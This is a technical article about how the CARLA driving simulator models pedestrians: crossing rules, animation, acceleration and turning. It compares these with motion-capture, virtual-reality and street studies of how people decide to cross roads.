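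Riaz and colleagues avoided the problem by switching off the AI controller for walkers that were supposed to cross and setting their direction and speed directly. This gives a script full control over the crossing rate. It also bypasses CARLA's stop-and-check rule, so the script needs its own rule for when walkers cross.

### Older and newer versions

The crossing rules described so far run in the client, not on the server. In CARLA's older Unreal Engine 4 code, *WalkerAIController.h* describes the server's controller as an actor that "does nothing" except represent the real one on the client side.

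This arrangement could affect walking speed, because the client can miss simulation steps when the simulator runs without waiting for it. The current navigation code makes up for the missed time, up to one second per update, and a comment in CARLA's code links this correction to a reported bug. Before the fix, a client that caught only every third step would presumably have moved its walkers at a third of their set speed, or about 0.5 metres per second. Datasets recorded in this mode with older versions may therefore contain unusually slow pedestrians.

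The newest code adds a second system, which runs on the server and applies to maps that use World Partition, an Unreal Engine feature that loads large maps in pieces. CARLA's *AWalkerController Class Reference* gives a default speed of 1.39 metres per second and describes a stricter rule, under which only walkers marked as "crossers" may use the road or the crosswalks. The program picks crossers at random, using the same share that controls access to open road in the client.

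The same setting therefore has different effects on different maps. With a share of 30%, all walkers in the client's system can use crosswalks, and 30% of them can also use the road. In the server's system, only 30% can cross at all, and with a share of zero, no walker would ever cross a street.

The stop-and-check rule doesn't run on these maps either, because it is part of the client's code and the new controller class has no equivalent function. The walkers keep their physics switched on, so the engine moves them as bodies that can collide, whereas the older system places them at the next position. A researcher who repeats an older experiment on one of the new maps should measure the crossing rate again before comparing results.

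### Scripted crossings

In many CARLA tests, a script places a pedestrian beside the road and sends them across when the ego vehicle comes close. These scripted crossings don't use the random destination or the 6-metre search.

Scenic, a programming language for describing scenarios, has a ready-made behaviour of this kind for CARLA. The pedestrian starts to move when a chosen vehicle comes within a set distance, 10 metres by default. The script then keeps adjusting the pedestrian's speed so that the pedestrian and the vehicle reach the same spot at the same time. A minimum speed, 1 metre per second by default, keeps the pedestrian moving if the vehicle stops.

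Such a script reliably produces a close encounter, which is useful for testing whether the software brakes at all. With a free walker, a close encounter might take hours of simulated driving.

The scripted pedestrian responds to the car in the opposite way from a real person. Suppose the car is 10 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 5 metres per second, so it will arrive in 2 seconds, while the pedestrian has 3 metres to go. The script sets the pedestrian's speed to 1.5 metres per second. If the driver then slows so that the car needs 3 seconds, the script slows the pedestrian to 1 metre per second, and the two are still on course to meet. A real pedestrian could use the extra second to get across. Slowing down doesn't help the driver avoid the scripted pedestrian until the pedestrian has reached the minimum speed.

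## How simulated bodies walk, and how real bodies do

CARLA's navigation code calculates a walker's position at each simulation step. A separate animation system moves the walker's legs, much as in a video game.

### A walk cycle on a moving body

A game character has an outer surface, which represents skin and clothes, and a skeleton of joints inside it. When a joint rotates, the surface around it and the rest of the limb move with it. An animation clip lists the rotation of every joint at successive moments. A walking clip usually contains one full cycle, a left step and a right step, which the engine repeats.

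The engine picks and blends clips according to speed. Autodesk's *Set Locomotion*, a help page for an older crowd-animation tool, describes the usual order. The program first sets each figure's position and velocity, then uses the speed to blend standing, walking and running cycles into a pose. TIER IV's driving simulator likewise has one component for a pedestrian's animation clips and another that moves the pedestrian.

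The body and the feet move separately, so the feet can slide over the ground when their speeds don't match. Suppose a clip shows somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second, with one cycle per second. A foot on the ground moves backwards relative to the hips at 1.4 metres per second, so it stays still on the pavement only if the body moves forwards at the same speed. If the program moves the body at 1 metre per second, the foot slips backwards at 0.4 metres per second, or 24 centimetres in the 0.6 seconds it spends on the ground. Playing the clip at 71% of its normal speed removes the slip, but the figure then takes full-length steps in slow motion, whereas people who slow down also shorten their steps.

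### How CARLA animates its walkers

In CARLA, the command that updates a walker contains a position, an orientation and a separate speed value, according to CARLA's code reference. The speed drives the walking animation, as CARLA's changelog explains for replayed recordings. If a script moves a walker only by changing its position, the figure stands upright and glides along the street.

CARLA's *WalkerAnim.h* (2026) extends Unreal's standard animation class with only a stored pose and a weight for blending that pose with the animation. The weight is zero by default, so the walker shows only the standard animation. The class has no variable for tiredness, a heavy bag or attention to traffic. The walk cycle and the blend from standing to walking are Unreal assets outside this code.

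CARLA's 37 pedestrian models differ in build and clothing, but they all have the same arrangement of bones, according to CARLA's *Walker Bone Control*, so a single walk cycle can animate any of them. For each model, CARLA's *PedestrianParameters.h* stores a gender, an age group, a list of speeds and whether the model can use a wheelchair. The navigation code uses none of this when it accelerates or turns a walker. (Other synthetic datasets have even less variety. Schoovaerts, Ning and Vandewalle (2026), in *UnrealEvent*, used a single pedestrian model and suspect that this hurt their detector on real recordings.)

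CARLA lets users pose a walker's skeleton with functions that read the bones, set them, copy the current pose from the animation, and blend a custom pose with the walk cycle. A script could in principle make a walker glance over its shoulder, but the blending weight applies to the whole body. At full weight, the legs hold the custom pose until the script sends another, so a script that turns a walking figure's head also has to supply the legs' positions at every step. Experiments that put recorded human motion into CARLA supply positions for the entire body this way.

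CARLA's pedestrian controller does not keep scripted movement within human limits. *WalkerController.h* (2026) sets the maximum walking speed at 4,096 centimetres per second, or about 147 km/h.

### Starting and stopping

CARLA's navigation code limits a walker's acceleration to 160 m/s², about 16 times the acceleration of a falling object. At that rate, a walker reaches its top speed of 1.47 m/s in 0.009 seconds. A simulation step usually lasts 0.03 to 0.05 seconds, so the walker goes from standing still to full speed within one step. The same limit applies to slowing down, so it can also stop within one step.

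A person needs time to start or stop walking. Gait laboratories measure the preparation for a first step with floor plates that record the pressure under each foot. Before the step, the pressure moves backwards and towards the foot that is about to step, which tips the body forwards and over the other leg. The stepping foot typically leaves the ground about half a second after the pressure first changes. Healthy adults then take one to three steps to reach their normal speed. An unplanned stop usually takes another step or two.

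A person who takes one second to accelerate evenly to 1.47 metres per second covers 18 centimetres in the first half second, while a CARLA walker covers 73. After a full second, the walker is about 0.7 metres ahead, or half a second of walking, and it keeps that lead. If we also count the weight shift, a real pedestrian who decides to go at the same moment as the walker is about a second behind.

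A predictor trained on CARLA's walkers can recognise a start from two consecutive frames, because the speed jumps from zero to its maximum. On a street, it would have to detect a few centimetres of movement. When driving software is tested in the simulator, a walker's body gives no warning before the walker steps out, so the test is harder than it would be with a real pedestrian.

These constants belong to the navigation system that runs in CARLA's client. On the newer maps where the server moves the walkers, Unreal's movement component controls acceleration, so walkers there may start moving differently.

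### Turning and looking

CARLA stores one heading for each walker and turns the whole figure towards its direction of travel. At each simulation step, it turns the figure by a share of the remaining angle equal to 6 × min(v/1.5, 1) × Δt, where v is the walker's speed in metres per second and Δt is the step length in seconds. At 1.47 metres per second and 20 steps per second, the share is 29%. If the walker's path bends by 90 degrees, the figure turns 26 degrees in the first step and 19 in the second, and has about 3 degrees left to turn after half a second.

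The simulated walker's path therefore changes before its body turns, and for a moment it moves partly sideways. Crowd steering rounds off corners a little, which makes this less noticeable on gentle bends. In laboratory studies of real people turning while walking, by contrast, the head usually turns first, then the trunk, and the path changes last.

The navigation code has a function for making a walker look at something, but it doesn't control the head. It gives the walker a velocity towards the target, equal to one ten-thousandth of the distance per second, and the turning rule then rotates the body. For a car 20 metres away, that is 0.002 metres per second. The rule turns slow walkers slowly, so a walker facing at right angles to the car would turn by less than 1 degree in the first second.

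The turning rule also produces an artefact at the start of each recording. Every new walker starts with the same heading, whatever its route, and takes about half a second to turn the right way. Discarding the first second of each recording keeps this artefact out of training data.

### Variation between steps and between people

No two steps of a real walk are identical. In healthy adults, the time per stride (a left and a right step) typically varies by about 2%, or 20 milliseconds for a stride of 1.1 seconds. The sideways distance between the feet varies more, by 2 or 3 centimetres around an average of roughly 10. A looped animation clip has no such variation. If the cycle lasts exactly one second and the camera records 30 frames per second, a walker at constant speed repeats the same 30 poses every cycle.

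The missing variation in timing probably makes little difference to camera footage, since 20 milliseconds is less than the interval between two frames. The repeated poses are more likely to be a problem, because a network can memorise them. In *Capturing and Simulating Realistic Pedestrian Movements*, a doctoral thesis at Saarland University, Sprenger (2025) argues that systems trained on a single clip will overfit to it, or will be proven to work only with that clip. This is reasonable, but Sprenger does not test it in the thesis.

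Age changes how people walk. Sprenger cites measurements by Dommes and colleagues in which crossing speed averaged 1.46 metres per second in a group with a mean age of 28 and 1.08 in a group with a mean age of 77. Older people also take shorter steps, place their feet further apart and keep both feet on the ground for more of each walking cycle than younger adults, who do so for about a fifth of it. A heavy backpack also lengthens the time both feet are down and makes the wearer lean forwards, while a bag carried in one hand restricts the swing of that arm.

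A CARLA user can match an older pedestrian's lower speed with one setting. But if this only slows the walk cycle, the pedestrian still has a young person's gait.

Women and men also differ more in how they move than in how fast they walk. Sprenger recorded 12 women and 12 men, who wore suits with motion sensors and moved freely around an area of 4.5 by 12 metres. The women averaged 1.23 metres per second and the men 1.21. Sprenger then trained an animation model on the recordings and showed 21 viewers the generated figures as moving dots, all with the same bone lengths. The viewers identified the intended sex in about 75% of the clips, where guessing would give 50%. The generated women swayed more at the hips, while the generated men moved their shoulders more and held their elbows further out.

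This shows that people can see the difference, but not that a crossing predictor would predict better if its training data included both kinds of walk. None of the 24 people was about to cross a road.

### Recording people who are about to cross

Researchers have studied where and when people cross far more than how their bodies move beforehand. Sprenger found almost no research on posture before a crossing, apart from work by Kalantarov and colleagues on which foot people use to step onto the road. Sprenger's thesis therefore reports new motion-capture studies with over 150 participants, but only the study on a real street, with 20 of them, analyses posture in detail.

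That study took place on a campus road with a 30 km/h limit and a zebra crossing. Ten women and ten men aged 18 to 34 wore a suit with 19 motion sensors, and a headset tracked their position. They walked along the street in three conditions: only walking, looking over their shoulder for a bus, and crossing to the other side. Sprenger chose the bus task because it resembles the start of a crossing. For each trial, he measured the lowest speed and how far the head, shoulders, hips and walking direction turned towards the street.

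Participants turned their shoulders and hips and changed their walking direction significantly more before crossing than when looking for the bus. They also slowed down the most before crossing. Head rotation did not differ significantly, so a camera that registers only head turns could fail to distinguish somebody waiting for a bus from somebody about to cross.

Sprenger also concludes that the hips and shoulders turn before the path changes, which would make their rotation an early warning, but the evidence for this is weaker. The statistical test compared the largest rotation before the first step onto the road, which includes the turn into the road itself, so the test can't show whether the rotation or the path change came first. Sprenger inferred the order from a qualitative look at the recordings, though it agrees with the laboratory findings on turning.

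The setting also limits the result. All participants approached by walking along the street, so they had to turn to cross. Someone already standing at the kerb facing the road doesn't need to turn, so only a weight shift or a first step would show that they are about to cross. Looking for a bus coming from behind also requires an unusually large head turn. Head movement might still distinguish people who are about to cross from people who are just walking past.

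On ordinary streets, most pedestrians look before they cross, but fewer hesitate at the kerb. In studies cited in Sprenger's thesis, Rasouli and colleagues found that 80% of pedestrians looked at the traffic before crossing, and Tom and colleagues saw 18% slow down or stop within the last half metre, while 80% kept walking.

### Germany, Japan and children

For a larger comparison, Sprenger had 60 people in Germany and 60 in Japan, half of them women in each country, cross a street in virtual reality 60 times each. They wore headsets and motion-capture suits and could walk freely in a space of 9 by 8 metres, enough to cross a road with two narrow lanes.

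| When crossing alone, without a zebra crossing | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed on the road | 1.43 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Median wait before crossing | 10.2 s | 14.1 s |
| Participants who failed to cross within 60 s in some trials | 1 | 23 |

CARLA's walkers have a top speed of 1.47 metres per second, midway between the two averages, so their speed is realistic once they are moving. But individual participants differed from their group's average by about 0.2 metres per second, while CARLA gives every walker the same default speed.

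Participants occasionally retreated after starting to cross, and CARLA's walkers have no rule for this. Over the whole experiment, the Japanese participants broke off 119 crossing attempts (about 3.3 per 100 trials) and the German participants broke off 56 (about 1.6 per 100).

The two groups also took different paths near a zebra crossing. German participants often cut its corners, entering the road before they reached the stripes. Japanese participants tended either to use the crossing properly or to ignore it and walk straight across. Sprenger attributes the differences to culture, but the study can't fully separate culture from age and recruitment, because the Japanese participants averaged 36 years old and came from the general population, while the German participants averaged 25 and came from a university.

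The suits recorded every participant's movements, but Sprenger did not analyse them in detail. The study therefore reports speeds, paths and aborted attempts, but not how German and Japanese pedestrians differ in posture before stepping out.

A pilot study with 12 children aged 5 to 13 used a similar set-up, with up to 21 crossings per child. Four of the five preschool children stopped early. In the roughly 90 valid trials without a zebra crossing or traffic light, Sprenger counted 21 false starts and 21 occasions when a child waited on the road to let traffic pass. The children averaged 1.66 metres per second on an open road but 1.18 when they had to step out between parked cars. Some leaned around the cars to see, others tried to look through the windows, and most broke into a run at least once.

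Sprenger ran no statistical tests because there were so few children, and the numbers are weak evidence about children in general. They do show the kinds of movement that a child model with an adult's walk cycle leaves out. For example, when a child's head appears around a parked car, it may be the only part of the child visible to an approaching camera.

### What a pose-based predictor could use

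A pose-based predictor first locates a person's joints in each video frame and then classifies the sequence, so it can only use movements large enough to show up in the joint positions. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows 1 centimetre at a distance of 20 metres as half a pixel, and an adult at that distance as about 85 pixels tall. The sizes below are calculated for that camera, not measured in an experiment.

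| Movement | Real person | In the image | CARLA's standard walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulders turn 45 degrees from facing the camera | 12 cm narrower | 6 pixels | Turn after the path has changed |
| Head turns 45 degrees from facing the camera | Nose moves 7 cm | 3 or 4 pixels | Turns only with the whole body |
| Weight shift before the first step | About 3 cm | 1 or 2 pixels | None |
| Distance covered half a second after starting, seen from the side | 18 cm | 9 pixels | 73 cm, or 37 pixels |

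Shoulder turn is the most promising early cue, because it is large enough to see and Sprenger's street study links it to crossing. If it came half a second before the change of path, a car at 50 km/h would gain 7 metres in which to react. The weight shift is well established in the laboratory, but at 20 metres it could easily be too small to distinguish from the joint detector's errors. At 5 metres it would appear four times as large, but a car at 50 km/h could no longer stop in time.

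CARLA can supply exact joint positions for training such systems, and *Retrieve pedestrian ground truth bones through API* explains how to read them. The labels accurately record how the simulated body moves, including that it changes direction before its torso turns. A predictor trained on them has no basis for using a turning torso as an early sign of a change in direction, because in its training data the torso always turns after the change.

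The claim that this harms predictions on real streets is an inference. Sprenger's experiment shows that people move differently before crossing, but he did not train a predictor with and without those movements. A direct test would animate the same simulated crossings twice, once with the standard walk cycle and once with recorded human movement, train a predictor on each version, and compare the two on real video.

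Adding a single cue by hand could make the problem worse. If a programmer makes only the walkers who are about to cross turn their heads, a predictor can learn that a turned head means crossing, and a car relying on it would then brake for people looking for their bus. The simulation also needs pedestrians who look at the traffic and stay on the pavement.

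## How people decide to cross, measured on streets and in virtual reality

A pedestrian at the kerb has to judge whether there is time to cross before the next car arrives, whereas CARLA's walkers only check whether a vehicle is within 6 metres. Most measurements of how people make this judgement come from laboratories with simulated traffic, because testing short gaps with real cars would endanger participants.

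### The gaps people accept

In *Elderly Pedestrians' Visual Timing Strategies in a Simulated Street-Crossing Situation*, Cavallo, Lobjois and colleagues asked 78 people to cross a strip of laboratory floor 4.2 metres wide between two simulated cars, without running, if they thought it safe. The participants were aged 20 to 30, 60 to 70 or 70 to 80. Three screens showed the traffic approaching from the left. A cable at the waist tracked each participant's position, and the picture changed as they walked. The cars drove at 40 or 60 km/h, between 1 and 7 seconds apart, and each person completed 30 trials.

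In such experiments, people nearly always refuse the shortest gaps and accept the longest. In between, the acceptance rate follows an S-shaped curve, which researchers usually describe with a logistic function:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g − m)/s))

Here g is the time gap, m is the gap a person accepts half the time, and s determines how gradually the curve rises. Cavallo and colleagues found an average m of 3.74 seconds for cars at 40 km/h. If s were 0.5 seconds (a value assumed for illustration), people would accept 19% of 3-second gaps, 63% of 4-second gaps and 93% of 5-second gaps.

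Participants could use a 3.74-second gap, even though the youngest group took 4.06 seconds to cross, because they started early. With cars travelling at 40 km/h, they set off on average 1.17 seconds before the rear of the first car had passed them, which gave them 4.9 seconds to cross. CARLA's walkers can't time their start this way, because their check does not distinguish a car about to clear the path from one about to block it.

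People almost always refuse a 1-second gap, but a CARLA walker would accept one in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h, because the car is still 11 metres away.

On a real street, researchers cannot control the gaps between vehicles. If most gaps on a quiet road last longer than 8 seconds, the average accepted gap will be long, even if the pedestrians would have accepted 4 seconds. Field studies therefore need to record the gaps people refuse as well as those they accept.

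### Speed and distance

In the experiment by Cavallo and colleagues, the average time gap people accepted fell from 3.74 seconds when the car approached at 40 km/h to 3.18 seconds at 60 km/h, while the average distance rose from 42 to 53 metres. At 60 km/h, someone who judged only by time would still have accepted 3.74 seconds, and someone who judged only by distance would still have accepted 42 metres, which is 2.5 seconds at that speed. The average participant was about halfway between the two.

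Within this average, the older participants accepted gaps 0.72 seconds shorter when the cars were faster, while the youngest group showed no significant change.

A crossing counted as unsafe if the participant reached the far side less than 1.5 seconds before the second car arrived. By that standard, 30% of crossings were unsafe at 40 km/h and 51% at 60 km/h. Participants were more likely to refuse safe gaps when cars were slower. Of the gaps they refused, 26% were long enough to cross safely at 40 km/h, compared with 8.5% at 60 km/h.

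Other experiments gave mixed results on whether younger adults also accept shorter gaps when cars are faster. Lobjois and Cavallo (2007), in *Age-related differences in street-crossing decisions*, had people stand in front of a screen and press a button to show whether they would cross. Under a time limit, all age groups chose shorter gaps for faster cars, but without one, young people accepted the same time gap at every speed. Oxley, Ihsen and colleagues (2005), in *Crossing roads safely*, tested people aged 30 to 45, 60 to 69 and over 75, and found that all three groups based their decisions mainly on the vehicle's distance. Many of those over 75 chose gaps that were too short.

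The cause is also in dispute. Distance may be easier to see, because the image of a faraway car grows very slowly, or people may try to judge the arrival time and get it wrong. *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates* favours the second explanation as a hypothesis, since a vehicle's speed also distorts people's estimates of when it will arrive. A programmer who wants realistic pedestrians has to make the decision to cross depend either on distance or on a biased estimate of time.

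### Age, hurry, waiting and company

Older people walk more slowly and partly compensate for this when crossing. *The effects of aging on street-crossing behavior* reports that older adults chose longer gaps in traffic than younger ones and set off sooner. In the three-screen experiment, the two older groups needed 0.25 and 0.50 seconds longer to cross and accepted gaps about 0.3 seconds longer, although the difference in gaps was not significant.

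In the virtual-reality experiment in *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (2026), people accepted shorter gaps in traffic when they were in a hurry and waited for longer ones when the vehicles were larger. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) found that simulator participants in Japan chose larger gaps than those in Germany.

The effect of waiting time is harder to interpret. People may become impatient and accept a shorter gap after a long wait, but those still waiting after a minute are also likely to be the more cautious ones. Suppose half the pedestrians at a kerb accept gaps of at least 4 seconds and the other half need at least 6. If the first several gaps are 5 seconds long, only the cautious half will still be waiting afterwards, and the average accepted gap will rise with waiting time even though no one's minimum has changed. A study has to follow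 the same person through several waits to separate impatience from this sorting effect.

Most of these experiments test one person at a time. In *Does another pedestrian matter?*, Feng, Xu and colleagues put two people in the same virtual street, where they could see each other and walk around. The second person's presence significantly changed how participants moved while crossing. In CARLA, one walker's decision to cross does not affect another's.

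### Cars that give way

The gap experiments above used cars that never slowed down. When a car might yield, the effect of speed can reverse, because a low speed suggests the driver will stop. According to the literature review in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), pedestrians rely on this cue especially when the car is already close to the crosswalk. They are also more likely to start crossing if the car stops further back. A realistic pedestrian model therefore needs to respond to changes in speed as well as to speed.

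According to the same review, pedestrians in light traffic tend to wait for a gap in all lanes. In dense traffic, where such gaps are rare, they may cross lane by lane, known as rolling crossing.

### Crossing in front of automated vehicles

Early evidence suggests that an automated car's movement matters more to pedestrians than whether it has a driver to make eye contact with. In July and August 2026, researchers in Chemnitz had people encounter a shuttle that was supposedly driving itself, driven by a human or controlled remotely. The supposed type of control made no significant difference to how participants rated the encounter, but how the shuttle braked and where it stopped made a substantial difference, according to idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), a press release on the first results. Participants' ratings may not match how they would act, though.

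In *Vehicle-pedestrian interactions at uncontrolled locations*, Uzondu, Kalantari and colleagues (2022) linked a desktop driving simulator to a CAVE, a room with traffic projected onto its walls. Pedestrians were less likely to cross in front of an automated car than in front of a human-driven one, apparently because the two cars moved differently.

Individual pedestrians' movements on real streets are hard to predict. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026) analysed recordings of 137 adults crossing in front of sensor-equipped cars in Boston and Singapore. (The paper calls the cars autonomous, but a person may have been driving.) Its model used the car's position and movement to classify each second of walking as speeding up or slowing down. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 52% for always choosing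 the more common answer. In the model, pedestrians were more likely to speed up when the car's image, as seen by the pedestrian, was growing rapidly, but more likely to slow down when its relative speed was high, although both suggest a fast approach. With accuracy this low, neither link is a good basis for programming a simulated pedestrian.

A controlled experiment with a real vehicle must pose almost no danger to participants. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second. To match its pace, participants had to place a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. Whenever the two were on course to collide, the vehicle chose between full and half speed with probabilities from a game-theory model, so people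 couldn't count on it to yield. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the recorded conflicts.

The model fit best when it treated a collision as being as bad as a 3-second delay, possibly because participants were only avoiding uncomfortable closeness to the vehicle. A safety operator had to stop the vehicle three times, and the pedestrians involved later said they had been testing the operator on purpose. Using a real vehicle does not recreate the danger of traffic if participants know that someone will stop it.

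### Putting a real person inside CARLA

Virtual reality can stage a dangerous encounter without hurting anyone. At the University of Alcalá in Spain, Martín Serrano, Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2022), in *Insertion of real agents behaviors in CARLA autonomous driving simulator*, described a way for a live person to control a CARLA pedestrian. With later improvements, it works as follows:

1. The researchers download a street layout from OpenStreetMap, convert it into a CARLA map and add details such as parked cars and plants.
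2. They attach a virtual camera to a walker's head and show its picture in a Meta Quest 2 headset. The walker moves and turns with the headset, and two hand controllers move its hands.
3. The participant straps on 17 motion sensors, and separate software records the whole body's movement.
4. CARLA has no sound, so the researchers add wind, birdsong and an engine noise that changes with the throttle and brake.
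5. A script drives the car while the participant walks around a clear area of floor. One step on the floor is one step in the virtual street.
6. Afterwards, the researchers import the recorded body movement into the scene and replay it with the car's cameras, lidar and radar switched on.

Martín Serrano and colleagues reported in 2023 that switching off the simulated car's sensors speeds up the live virtual-reality session to 18 frames per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 km/h still jumps 46 centimetres between frames. The replay can run as slowly as necessary to produce the sensor data, which shows a digital body hesitating and turning as the participant did.

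Driving software that depends on those sensors can't react to the person during the live session, so this set-up is better for studying people and recording training data than for closed-loop tests.

### The same crossing, real and virtual

Data from virtual reality are useful only if people behave there roughly as they do on a real street. The VR-to-street difference is the difference between a real person's behaviour in these two settings. The Alcalá group calls it the "behavioural gap", which is easy to confuse with the behaviour gap between simulated and real pedestrians.

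For *Behavioural Gap Assessment of Human-Vehicle Interaction in Real and Virtual Reality-Based Scenarios*, Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) built a virtual copy of a crosswalk at their university to compare how people behave in the two settings. Eighteen people aged 24 to 62, six of them women, took part. Half the participants had never used a virtual-reality headset.

In each trial, the participant stood with their back to the road and turned around when the car was about 40 metres away. Parked cars and plants blocked the view, so they had to take two or three steps before they could see the car. It approached at 30 km/h and always stopped, except in a warm-up trial without a crossing. The real car drove itself, with a backup driver and a supervisor on board.

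The car braked either gently, at 0.9 m/s², or hard, at 1.8 m/s². From 30 km/h, it needs 39 metres to stop when braking gently and 19 when braking hard. It therefore began gentle braking almost as soon as the participant turned around, but kept its full speed for another 2.5 seconds before braking hard. In half of the trials, a light strip on the front of the car turned from red to green after 30% of the braking distance, to signal that the car had detected the pedestrian and would stop.

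For each trial, the researchers identified the moment when the participant decided to cross. For participants who had stopped, this was their first visible movement into the crosswalk. For those who had only slowed down, it was the moment they sped up again. The table shows how strong the evidence is for a difference between the two settings on each measure.

| Difference tested | Gentle, no light | Hard, no light | Gentle, light | Hard, light |
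|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car further away at the decision on the street | 99.8% | 99.3% | 88.0% | 77.6% |
| Longer look at the car before deciding in VR | 95.9% | 88.4% | 67.5% | 33.9% |
| Longer look at the car while crossing in VR | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Felt safer on the street | 99.4% | 92.2% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Braking seemed more aggressive in VR | 67.7% | 87.9% | 58.3% | 30.1% |
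| Light gave more confidence in VR | – | – | 95.0% | 77.6% |

These percentages, which the paper calls certainties, correspond to one minus the p-value of a one-sided test. Values of 95% or more meet the usual standard for significance, and values below 50% mean the observed difference was in the opposite direction to the one tested. The percentages do not measure the size of a difference.

Without the light, people let the car come closer before deciding to cross in virtual reality than on the street, but the difference was not significant with the light. They also moved less in VR, taking between 2.2 and 2.7 strides in the 4 seconds around the decision, depending on the condition, compared with between 2.3 and 3.3 on the street.

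The most consistent difference is that people in VR kept looking at the car while they crossed. Martín Serrano and colleagues suggest that the participants were curious about the car. The headset's narrow field of view may also contribute, because wearers have to turn their heads to keep a car in sight.

The researchers combined four of the measures to estimate how certain it was that people were more cautious in VR. With no light, they report 99.9% certainty for gentle braking and 99.7% for hard braking. With the light on, the figures were 72.5% and 26.4%. The two high figures are probably inflated. Fisher's method, used to combine the measures, assumes independent tests, but somebody who watches an approaching car for longer will necessarily decide when it is closer. The paper also doesn't report the order of the two settings, so practice may have affected the comparison.

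Because the car always stopped, the experiment measured how soon people trust a yielding car, but not which gaps they accept in front of a car that keeps going.

### Limits of both methods

People in virtual reality know that the car can't hurt them. Some of the six people who tried the first version of the Alcalá system said they did not feel really threatened. Some of the later group of 18 found the braking too cautious to be threatening and had trouble telling where the car would stop. Headsets can also distort how far away things seem, though newer ones do this less.

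Results also depend on whether participants walk. *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* (2023) found that people who didn't physically cross accepted significantly shorter gaps and felt less stress. Cavallo and colleagues concluded that pressing a button represents actual crossing decisions quite well, but they compared their results with an earlier experiment on different people, and such a comparison could easily miss a difference of half a second.

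Observing people on real streets avoids these problems, but researchers can't stage dangerous situations there. Virtual reality makes it easier to collect many crossings. Vasquez and Farooq (2019), in *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System Using Naturalistic Dataset*, used 2,463 virtual crossings by 160 people, with position and viewing direction recorded every tenth of a second. They criticised CARLA for leaving out such details, including aborted crossings.

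### Whether relative effects carry over

Researchers often defend virtual reality by distinguishing absolute from relative validity. Suppose people accept 60% of 4-second gaps and 90% of 5-second gaps on a street, but 40% and 75% in a headset. The headset rates are wrong, but people still accept the longer gap more often, so the headset has relative validity without absolute validity. If such relative effects hold generally, researchers can use VR to find out what influences pedestrians and take the actual values from street data.

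Some comparisons support this. Feldstein and Peli (2020), in *Pedestrians Accept Shorter Distances to Light Vehicles Than Dark Ones*, showed 30 people light and dark cars on a real road and in a virtual copy, and people were more wary of the dark ones in both. At Alcalá, gentle braking led people to decide while the car was further away, both on the street and in VR. Part of this follows from the car's motion, because 3 seconds after the participant turned around, a gently braking car was about 19 metres away and a hard-braking one about 15. When the car braked gently, the green light also had the same effect in both settings.

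When the car braked hard, however, the light led people to decide earlier only in VR. The researchers suspect it was easier to notice in the headset than in sunlight. An experiment run only in VR would have overestimated how much such a light helps.

The effect of speed is a more serious exception. In *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues ran the same procedure in a CAVE, in a virtual reality headset, and on a test track with a real car. People accepted the most gaps on the track. The car's speed significantly affected their decisions in both simulators but not on the track. In *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, Feldstein and Dyszak (2020) compared 30 people's decisions on a real street and in a virtual copy of it. In the copy, decisions seemed to depend on the car's distance rather than its time to arrival, which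 left people with smaller safety margins.

This casts doubt on some of the best-known results about pedestrians, because the experiments by Oxley, Lobjois, Cavallo and their colleagues all used simulated traffic. The tendency to accept shorter gaps in front of faster cars may be real but smaller on a street than in a simulator. A model fitted only to simulator data could make pedestrians too reckless in front of fast cars and too timid in front of slow ones.

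There is also no simple way to correct for the difference between virtual reality and the street. Participants were more cautious in virtual reality at Alcalá and in Schneider and colleagues' comparison, but left smaller safety margins there in Feldstein and Dyszak's. A correction such as adding half a second to every virtual gap would improve some results and make others worse. Models need measurements from real roads, particularly for speed.

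### CARLA's assumptions and the measurements

The table uses the default rules for walkers that CARLA's client controls.

| CARLA's walkers | People | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Set off if no vehicle is within 6 m | At 40 km/h, accept half of the gaps of 3.7 s (42 m) | Simulated street, Cavallo and colleagues |
| Ignore a vehicle's speed | Older people accept shorter time gaps at higher speeds; results for younger people vary | Simulators; the effect may be weaker on real roads |
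| Treat a stopped car like a moving one | Decide sooner when a car brakes early | Street and VR, Martín Serrano and colleagues |
| All use the same crossing rule | Differ by age, hurry and country | Mostly simulators |
| Check once at the kerb | May cross lane by lane in dense traffic | Literature review, *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* |
| Have no rule for turning back | Broke off 1.6 to 3.3 crossings per 100 trials | VR, Sprenger |
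| Ignore other walkers' decisions to cross | Move differently when another person is present | VR, Feng and colleagues |

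## Experiments that replace CARLA's pedestrian with a model of human crossing decisions

In 2026, two research groups replaced CARLA's standard walker with models of human crossing decisions and counted how often cars hit each kind of pedestrian. One group also used the simulated pedestrians to tune a car's braking.

Researchers have modelled pedestrians in several ways. In social force models, a pedestrian moves as if pulled towards the destination and pushed away from obstacles and other people. State machines switch the pedestrian between modes such as waiting, crossing and retreating according to fixed rules. Game-theory models treat the pedestrian and the driver as players whose best choices depend on what the other does. In reinforcement learning, a simulated pedestrian learns by trial and error, with rewards for getting across and penalties for collisions. Some researchers add human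 limits such as imprecise vision and delayed movement, because a pedestrian with perfect information and instant reactions learns to cross in ways no person could.

### How the COMMOTIONS model works

*Explaining human interactions on the road* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combines several psychological theories into a model of a pedestrian and a driver whose straight paths cross. Later work calls the model COMMOTIONS.

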